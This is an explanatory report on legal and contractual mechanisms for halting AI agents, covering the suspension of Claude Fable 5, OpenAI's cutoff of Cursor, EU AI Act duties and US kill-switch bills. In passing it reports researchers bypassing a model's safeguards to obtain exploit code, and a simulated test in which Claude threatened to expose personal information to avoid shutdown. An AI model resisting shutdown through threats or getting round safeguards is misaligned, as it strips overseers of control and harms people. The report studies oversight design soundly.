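The government acted under its export control powers, which let it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its cloud.

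The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Anthropic had the same problem as A does when A sees only B's key, but on a much larger scale. It knew which group it had to stop serving but could not tell its members apart from other users. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also describes selective compliance as impractical.

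A nationality check at login might not have been enough for agents anyway. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the controls could extend to API calls from internal tools and autonomous agents. A company could break the rules if a foreign employee used the model through software that passed the request along. In the invoice example, A would need B to find out who works in C's finance office, and C to stop some of its staff from starting the agent. They could not have arranged this between Friday afternoon and Friday evening.

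Even the simpler task of cutting off everyone took several hours. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The last reply arrived just before 9:58 p.m. and the next request failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. The script tested only one user's connection, and others may have lost access earlier or later. The measurement is still useful because it shows the delay between a company receiving an order and the software stopping.

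The failed request returned error 404, the standard web code for "not found", with a message recommending the older model Opus 4.8. A person would understand the message, but a harness that reads only the code could treat the error as a mistyped model name. Switching to another provider's model in response would be harmless here because the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic complied but thought the order unjustified. It argued on 12 June that the technique was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Its later testing supported this, as every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. If that is right, a customer who followed the error message and switched to Opus 4.8 still had the ability that had worried the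 government. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process based on technical facts. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

The shutdown disrupted customers' work. Fable 5 had been steadily completing a software development workflow for ServeTheHome's writer when it stopped. The older models Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were still available but were much less accurate at the task. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) describes other companies confronting questions about continuity planning and their dependence on a model that another country's government could withdraw. Anthropic's current terms list a legal prohibition among the grounds for suspension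 and exclude liability for the resulting losses.

The model that came back on 1 July was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's involvement, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the returned model worse and complained in particular about restrictions on coding and basic biology. An agent that had run well on 11 June could now receive some of its answers from a weaker model partway through a task, so B would need to retest its product before telling C that everything was back to normal.

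### OpenAI and Cursor

A model provider can also cut access for reasons that have little to do with a dangerous agent. Cursor, an agent builder like B, makes a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already acquired xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models.

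OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep access to existing models but would not receive new ones. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

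OpenAI's stated reason was partly about safety. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and that it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its forthcoming Astra model. As evidence, it cited earlier breaches by Musk's companies, including his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget, he had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI did not claim that Cursor's agents had harmed anyone or that Cursor itself had broken the rules, and a company that fears immediate danger does not usually give 76 days' notice. The decision looks more like a supplier refusing to support a competitor it distrusts, even if the distrust is justified.

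Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said that OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were in talks to resolve the matter. Anthropic, whose Claude models also run in Cursor, promised to keep adding computing power for them. Cursor could cope with losing one supplier because it had several. A smaller agent builder that had written all its instructions for a single model would have had to spend the 76 days rewriting and testing them.

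The cut also would not have removed OpenAI's models from Cursor entirely. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that developers could enter their own OpenAI key and keep using the models for chat and some agent tasks. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor. International Business Times mentions a third route, through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. A personal key would not work for Cursor's background agents or automations. These features are the most likely to run unwatched, so developers who relied on them would have more to replace than those who mainly used chat.

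OpenAI treated these alternatives as a courtesy to developers and recommended some of them itself. In a safety emergency they would be gaps in the shutdown, because blocking B's account would not stop C from reaching the same model with its own key. The dispute also gives agent builders a commercial reason to add suppliers and an automatic fallback, like the one that took effect at 4:02 in the invoice example.

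## The EU AI Act: separate duties for the model, the agent and its user

Most of the halts described so far rested on contracts that let model providers cut off a customer but rarely obliged anyone to stop anything. The EU's AI Act does create some such obligations. It regulates a model separately from the AI system built on it, so A is responsible for the model and B for the system, while C has its own duties as the deployer. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, so being based in California does not exempt A.

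B's and C's duties depend mainly on the agent's purpose. The strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. An agent is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes recruitment, education and credit checks on individuals. It can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law also rewrote parts of Article 25, on how companies in the supply chain must help each other. It did not change the other articles that matter most for shutdown (14, 20, 26, 55 and 93).

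If B puts an agent on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once B significantly changes its design. Until then, B may keep selling the same version. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long for them, but the Omnibus does not settle whether replacing A's model with a newer one is a significant change.

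### What the agent builder must design and correct

Suppose B also sells a recruitment agent, which C's personnel department uses. According to Nannini and colleagues, such agents compare CVs with job requirements, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails. That makes the agent high-risk. A tool that only booked interviews might qualify for an exemption, but B would have to document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database.

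B probably could not avoid the rules by splitting the work among several sub-agents. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

Under Article 14, B must design the agent so that people can oversee it while it runs. Article 14(4)(e) requires B to enable the people in charge of oversight to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a kill switch. Overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so B could argue for a simpler control on a less dangerous agent.

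The Act does not define a safe state for an agent. Suppose the recruitment agent has ranked 400 applicants and put 150 rejection emails in a queue. If the button ends the agent's processes but leaves the queue running, 150 people will receive rejections after C's staff have pressed it. That would be hard to call a safe state, so B should connect the button to the queue too. But Article 14 doesn't mention queues, sub-agents or credentials, so a builder could interpret it more narrowly.

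Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to faults in its environment, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A refusal by A's servers in the middle of a task is a predictable fault, so B should plan for it, for example by making sure that the agent does not send half of a batch of interview invitations and leave the rest unsent.

Article 20 applies when B has reason to think that an agent it has sold does not comply with the Act. B must immediately correct the agent, disable it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, B must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and notify the authorities. Unlike C's own stop, this duty covers all of B's customers. But as in the credit-note example, B can reach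 copies on its customers' servers only if it has already built in a remote setting. Article 20 doesn't expressly require one, but a builder would find it difficult to disable an agent immediately without it.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires C to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the agent according to B's instructions. If C has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, C must suspend use. It must also, without undue delay, inform B and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products.

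Suppose a personnel officer notices that the agent has ranked almost every applicant with a career break at the bottom. Many of them are women returning from maternity leave, so the ranking may breach equality law. C must suspend the agent, even in the middle of a hiring round, and tell B and the authority. B must then find out whether the agent does the same for other customers and correct or disable it. If the ranking breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights, it counts as a serious incident, and B must normally report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

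This division of work is sensible because the officer can see the applicants and B can change the software, but it depends on the officer noticing the pattern. C monitors the agent according to B's instructions. If those instructions don't include comparing rejection rates between groups, C could follow them and still miss the pattern for months. Article 26 also sets no hours for oversight, so an agent that screens applications overnight could send hundreds of rejections before anyone with the authority to stop it arrives at work.

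National authorities can also order a halt. If one finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the Act, it can require the company concerned to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, which can be no longer than 15 working days. This is quick for a product recall, but the agent could process several more hiring rounds in that time unless C has already suspended it.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

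C can take on B's duties without intending to. Under Article 25(1), C becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that B did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If B assumed in its assessment that a person approves every rejection, and C turns off the approval step, C may have become the provider.

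The same happens if C gives a high-risk purpose to a system that is not high-risk. With an agent, this may require only a new instruction. Suppose C's personnel department starts using B's general office assistant, which sorts email and summarises documents, to shortlist job applicants. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) concludes that such a change would probably make the deployer the provider. C would then have to supply the stop function, documentation and formal assessment for software it did not write, although only B could change the harness.

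B must help in this situation. The Omnibus now specifies that B has to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give C targeted access for testing. But B owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case C must still provide a stop function, but has no right to B's help under this provision.

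The Commission's draft guidelines would make this exit harder to use. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), explains that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If B's instructions showed the assistant sorting job applications, B would probably be the provider of a high-risk system whatever its terms said. But the guidelines are still a draft, and the paper describes the question of intended use as unsettled.

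A company that uses enough computing power to modify a model can also become the provider of the model itself, which brings a different set of duties.

### What suppliers owe the agent builder

B cannot meet all these requirements alone, because it did not train the model and may not run the other services the agent uses. Article 25(4) therefore requires B and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that B needs to comply. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies. It also made breaches of this duty, and of the duty to help a new provider, subject to fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

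This gives B some bargaining power that it lacks under ordinary terms of service such as Anthropic's, which do not guarantee advance notice of a suspension. B could argue that a fail-safe plan for the recruitment agent requires A to return a distinct error code when it blocks the agent deliberately, and to warn B first when there is time. It would be harder for B to argue that it needs A to be able to cut off C's agent, since B can do so itself by no longer sending the agent's requests to A.

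Schnurr finds that Article 25(4) fits agents poorly because its wording suggests a separate agreement between B and every supplier. A recruitment agent might combine several specialised sub-agents, each with its own model, and search the web for information about an applicant's former employer. The search service becomes part of the system only when the agent calls it. The service's owner may never learn that it contributed to a hiring decision, and B has no practical way to sign an agreement with everyone whose service the agent might use.

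Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts. If B buys A's model through a cloud company, B would ask the cloud company, which would ask A. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with B concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that knew about and accepted such a use could not rely on those terms to avoid the duty.

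This is probably a more workable way to handle documentation than dozens of separate agreements. In an emergency it is slower, because each company in between has to read and forward the message. If A discovered on a Friday that its model had begun to misread dates on CVs, a warning sent through a reseller might not reach B until Monday. Schnurr accepts that serious incidents need faster exchanges and sometimes more detailed information. He recommends that agreements cover unprompted warnings from suppliers as well as answers to B's questions.

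He also identifies two gaps that would hinder an investigation. B has to keep the agent's logs only if they are under its control, and it usually has no access to the logs on A's servers. The Act requires B to cooperate with the authorities after a serious incident, but it creates no equivalent duty for the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other. A has to help B only as far as Article 25(4) and their agreement require.

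Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the CERRE project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper. Microsoft supplies models and cloud services to other companies and would benefit from a narrower duty on suppliers, so the recommendation to limit that duty deserves some scrutiny. But the problem of tools that an agent finds at runtime is real regardless of who paid for the research. The provisions that matter most for stopping an agent are Article 14 on human oversight and Article 20 on corrective action. Schnurr lists both among the provisions for which someone still has to work out what suppliers should share.

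### What the model provider must do

A has its own duties for the model, whatever B builds with it. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies like B documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Heavier duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A model falls into this class if its training used more than a set amount of computing power or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation, so a model may come under the heavier duties because it is suited to running agents.

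Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A systemic risk is one that could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights and spread widely through the companies that use the model. One recruitment agent with a faulty ranking would not be a systemic risk. A weakness in A's model that made every agent built on it obey hidden instructions in PDF files would be much more likely to count as one.

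The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. But the Omnibus's explanatory recitals state that such codes do not create this presumption, although model providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

Several parts of the Code deal with agents. Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities that providers should consider when they look for systemic risks, such as autonomous operation and long-term planning. Appendix 1.3.3 adds the conditions around the model, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. Under Appendix 3.2, providers must test a model in conditions that match its expected use. If customers will run it as an agent with tools, the tests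 should include tools, because a model that gives harmless answers in a chat window might behave differently when it can send emails.

Measure 5.1 lists ways for a provider to reduce the risks, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or restricting access at first to vetted API customers. OpenAI's limits on the help Astra gives with cybersecurity are a control of this type. The measure also suggests ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying the model behind an agent and using tools to monitor incidents. Identifying the model would help the victims of a fraudulent invoice find the right company to contact.

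A provider may choose among these examples, but under the Code, one that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict the model or refrain from deploying it, add safeguards and assess it again. The provider itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, with some input from independent evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use Article 93 to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. It can also request measures against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that ignores either kind of request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

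A Commission decision would have to state its grounds, unlike the US order against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic criticised for its lack of detail. The Commission's AI Office may also discuss the problem with the provider before making a request. A restriction would apply to the EU market rather than depend on each user's nationality, and A could more easily check which customers are in that market from their billing addresses. But it would still affect every European customer of the model, including those whose agents had never caused trouble.

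### No duty to halt one customer's agent

None of these provisions requires A to be able to halt C's agent individually. Articles 14, 20 and 26 apply to B and C. Article 55 deals with EU-wide risks, and Article 93 with the model as a product. The Code mentions access limits for individual customers only as one possible safeguard. Article 25(4) requires A to provide what B needs to comply, but B does not normally need A's help to halt the agent.

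Many model providers will be able to refuse some accounts and serve others anyway. A already needs this ability if it limits its model to vetted customers or searches requests for misuse. But A could meet its duties through training and filters, sell access through resellers and be unable to tell one deployer from another. That inability alone would not put A in breach of the Act.

A model developer that also builds the agent takes on the duties of the system's provider. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment agent in the EU, it would be responsible for the stop function and corrective action, as well as its duties for the model.

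The regulator would also change, because the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose model and software come from the same company or group. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a withdrawal or recall, and impose daily penalties. National authorities supervise B when it builds on A's model, and they supervise C unless C belongs to the provider's group. If a national authority suspects a problem with OpenAI's own agent, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office could answer informally sooner, but if it takes the full four months, a deployer that keeps using the agent could do a lot of damage.

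Stopping both the recruitment agent in the example and its underlying model could require two regulators. The national authority could order B to disable the agent, but only the Commission could ask A to restrict the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division of enforcement complicates responsibility for agents and may delay intervention. In an ordinary case, an order to B would be enough. The delay matters more when agents from many builders fail for the same reason and nobody yet knows whether the fault is in the model.

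### The gap around the invoice agent

C's invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify accounting agents as high-risk only if the agents assess creditworthiness, and Annex III covers credit checks on individuals, not companies. If C began using the agent to decide which private customers could buy on credit, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. As long as the agent only pays suppliers, Articles 14, 20 and 26 do not apply, even after December 2027.

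The remaining duties are lighter, and none requires anyone to stop a payment. Because one of the sub-agents emails suppliers, B must make sure the recipients know they are dealing with an AI system, a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026. A supplier who knows that a machine wrote the email may be quicker to question it. B and C must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, though the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Data protection law covers personal information in the invoices.

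Schnurr notes that EU market surveillance rules apply to all AI systems, whatever their risk category. B must inform the authorities if it believes its agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A manufacturer's financial loss to a fake supplier would not obviously count as such a danger.

On the Friday afternoon, the Act would not have required B to supply a stop button or C to appoint anyone to use it. C's finance manager cancelled the credential to protect C's money. A chose to block B's key and could have waited until Monday. The gap is more serious in the credit-note example, because B's other customers depend on B to act. Article 20 would require B to correct or disable a recruitment agent with a comparable fault, but with the invoice agent, customers must rely on B's contracts and its concern for its reputation.

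The shutdown duties under the Act compare as follows.

| Obligation | Recruitment agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ability to halt | B designs the stop function; C assigns people with the authority to use it | No specific duty |
| Decide to halt | C suspends use; B corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls | No specific duty |
| Obey an order | B and C obey the national authority; A obeys the Commission about its model | The same authorities, but B and C have fewer rules to break |
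| Tell others | C informs B and the authority; B informs deployers and the authority | B informs the authority if health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk |

There is a reasonable case for leaving the invoice agent out of the Act's high-risk rules, though it is strongest where C bears the loss itself. The rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a company that gives software access to its bank account already has a strong reason to watch it. Requiring formal assessments for all bookkeeping software would also be expensive and would mostly affect harmless products. The case is much weaker when a small supplier's payment goes to a criminal, or when customers cannot see a fault that B already knows about.

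Other EU laws may fill part of the gap. Nannini and colleagues' list of laws that can apply to agents includes the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected products, and the revised Product Liability Directive. Both give B reasons to repair a dangerous weakness, but neither was written to settle who should halt a running agent.

### Do the existing rules suit agents?

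The European Commission says the Act needs no separate category for agents, because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover" them. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating agents' safety and security. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act but no duties for agents. The term appears only in a list of technologies that describes what outside assessment bodies are qualified to examine.

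Nannini and colleagues accept that the definitions fit but object that companies have little guidance on applying them. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents that use tools or change their behaviour while running. The European standard that should explain human oversight, including Article 14, was still a confidential working draft, which the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. B therefore has to design its stop button before it knows what the standard will require for queues or sub-agents.

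Their most serious finding is that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. An agent that stores memories and adjusts to feedback may behave differently after six months even if nobody has changed its code. At some point this drift could amount to a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, but it is unclear where that point lies. B therefore needs records of the agent's behaviour as much as it needs the stop button. Nannini and colleagues advise builders to start with a full inventory of what the agent does, which systems and data it touches and whom it affects. C's staff would need the same inventory to stop the agent properly.

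Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical of the Act itself. They argue that it assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a fixed division of roles, and that agents fit all of these assumptions poorly. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a PlayStation. Most of these decisions would have looked minor to a person watching, so it is hard to say when that person should have stopped the agent.

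They also describe a simulated test in which Claude learned from company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Nannini and colleagues warn that training could teach agents to evade oversight. Both risks are reasons to build the stop function outside the model, so that it works regardless of how the model behaves. Article 14 allows this design but does not require it.

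Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need to change course soon. They doubt that disclosure between companies can solve the problem of divided responsibility, or that occasional checks by regulators are enough for systems that act continuously. The recruitment example partly supports them. The Act names a company to build the stop, a company to use it and a company to repair the fault, which is more than most contracts do, but it lacks a reliable way for them to warn each other quickly, especially when the fault begins with A.

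Guidance could improve that without a new law. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, but sets no date for them. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission list current in July 2026, still listed the guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain as planned. They could explain what a safe state means when several companies run parts of an agent, and what A should tell B before cutting it off. They could not make C's invoice agent high-risk. The Commission has a separate power to add uses to Annex III, but only within areas the annex already covers and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

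## United States bills: from SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to stop an agent depends mainly on what the agent is for. American legislators have instead based the duty on the model and how much it cost to train. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would create a similar duty nationwide and let the federal government order a shutdown. It was still in committee in late November 2026.

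### What SB 1047 required of developers

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both houses of the legislature at the end of August 2024. It applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The "developer" was the company that trained the model, though a company could also become a developer by very heavily fine-tuning an existing model. In the invoice example, A would be the developer if its model was large enough.

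Section 22602(k) defined a "full shutdown" as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, some fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software.

The bill did not define "controlled", although that word determined which models a developer had to be able to shut down. A developer clearly controls a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded. It is less clear whether a developer controls a model that a cloud company runs and resells under a contract with it, because the developer may have the right to stop the service but not the means.

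An agent is also a model combined with other software, so a lawyer could argue that C's whole invoice agent was a derivative. This would have made little practical difference, because A controls the model but not the harness on C's rented server. A would have complied by stopping the model, and the 25 finished payments in C's queue would still have gone out.

Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The timing makes sense because the shutdown had to cover the training run itself. The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol that described in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. It would have had to publish a redacted version and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

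But the developer chose the conditions. It could have decided to act only when there was a risk of what the bill called a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. No agency could order a shutdown directly, but the Attorney General could sue and ask for an injunction. The developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, but it had no specific duty to warn customers that their agents were about to stop working.

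When the developer shut a model down, it had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company used an agent to schedule repairs, for example, A might give it time to switch to a manual process. But A would have to know that the power company was using its model. If the company had bought its agent from B, A might see only B's key, and the bill did not require B to tell A who its customers were.

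The bill also required only a full shutdown, so a switch that cut off every customer in the world would have satisfied it, even if A could not block an individual account. A would never use such a switch over 31 fraudulent or doubtful invoices. SB 1047 therefore addressed disasters caused by the model but did little for a customer whose own agent had gone wrong.

### Why developers could not pass liability to customers

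Section 22606(c) would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation of the bill to another party in exchange for access to the developer's products. If A had trained its model without a working shutdown procedure, and somebody had suffered serious harm because A could not stop the model, A could not have relied on its terms of service to make B pay.

The clause would not have affected most of a term like Anthropic's, which requires B to defend Anthropic against some third-party claims, because it covered only liability for breaking SB 1047 itself. A could still have required B to build a stop button, but could not have used the contract to escape the consequences of not having one itself.

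Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

### How the definition of shutdown narrowed

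Earlier drafts were broader. In the California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024, a full shutdown covered the model and "all copies and derivative models" on any computer that the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster held or controlled, including computers that somebody else provided remotely. The wording it replaced appears to have been broader still, covering computers held by any "person".

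Taken literally, the June definition required something A could not do. If a customer downloaded A's model and ran it in an account with a large cloud company, that copy would be on a cluster operator's machines. A full shutdown would therefore have to include it, but A would have no connection to it.

The draft had an exception that may have been meant to solve this. It excluded models that people obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. An open-weight licence fits that description, since anyone can accept it by downloading the files. The standard terms that a small business accepts when it signs up for an API might also fit, though the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted to exempt those customers.

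The definition had changed by the committee hearing on 18 June. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the proposed amendments, lists the training of a covered model, a covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The condition about control applied only to the derivatives, but the committee told the open-source community to "rest easy" because developers would need to shut down only models they controlled themselves. The text that passed in August applied the condition to the model as well, which made this assurance accurate.

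A smaller change concerned the decision to shut down. Under the 5 June draft, developers had to describe the conditions that "would require" a full shutdown. The final version changed this to the conditions under which they "would enact" one. The final wording sounds more like a statement of the developer's plans than a standard that somebody else could apply.

### The veto

SB 1047 placed no shutdown duty on ordinary deployers. The June draft expressly excluded end users and companies that build applications on another company's model, and the final definition of a developer had the same effect. Under the bill, B could have sold the invoice agent without a stop button, and C could have run it without authorising anyone to stop it. The bill did place a separate shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters.

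Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the same committee quotes in *SB 53* (2025), he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

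For agents, the criticism about scope is partly right. C's invoice agent could send the same fraudulent payments with a much cheaper model, because the damage depends on the bank credential. A rule based on training costs would then miss the agent. This is a reason to give B and C duties too, but it doesn't show that the largest models can do without an off switch. If A's model develops a fault that affects every agent built on it, B and C can each stop only their own part. The committee quotes no objection to the shutdown duty itself.

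### SB 53 and the disclosure that disappeared

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study the most advanced models. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then proposed SB 53, a narrower bill based on the group's June 2025 report. The new bill relied mainly on transparency.

In July 2025 the committee added a provision to SB 53 that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. A developer without that ability could comply by saying so. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explanation of the July draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, confirms that the draft would not have required anyone to build a kill switch. The provision would have applied only to models the developer still controlled.

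Even this would have let B compare model providers before choosing one, and let officials know which companies could carry out an order. But the provision is absent from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

Lawmakers probably removed the provision in September. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, records amendments on 17 July, just after the committee vote, and on 2 and 5 September. The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists many concessions to the bill's opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It mentions simpler disclosure requirements in general but not this provision, so the reason for the removal is unclear.

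The remaining shutdown duty is indirect. If their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, developers of the largest models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". They must also comply with it, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that promises to shut down a model under certain conditions must therefore keep that promise while it remains in the framework, but no specific rule requires the framework to mention shutdown.

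Few agent failures would count as critical safety incidents. The July draft included a loss of control that caused financial damage, but the enacted law requires death or bodily injury in that category. An agent that emptied C's bank account would normally fall outside it. Financial damage can still count as part of a catastrophe, but only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

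Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. The bill would put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge of AI shutdowns. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules.

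A company must meet three conditions to be a "covered entity". It must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. It must make that technology available to a third party through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

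A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. An AI system can be either the AI itself or software that uses it to operate autonomously. The second category describes an agent well, which causes some of the difficulties below.

DHS would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. In doing so, it would have to consider the costs to small businesses, the technology's importance to national security, and how companies make model weights available. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt.

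Applied to four kinds of company, the tests give these results.

| Company | Operates it? | Offers it to others? | Earns $500 million from it? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that sells API access | Yes | Yes | Yes for the largest laboratories, but perhaps not for each new model | Yes, with a possible gap for new models |
| Large agent builder on another company's model | Yes, if it hosts the agent | Probably | Depends on how DHS attributes the revenue | Possibly |
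| Bank that uses an agent internally | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company that only publishes weights | Not for other people's copies | Probably not | Unlikely | Probably not |

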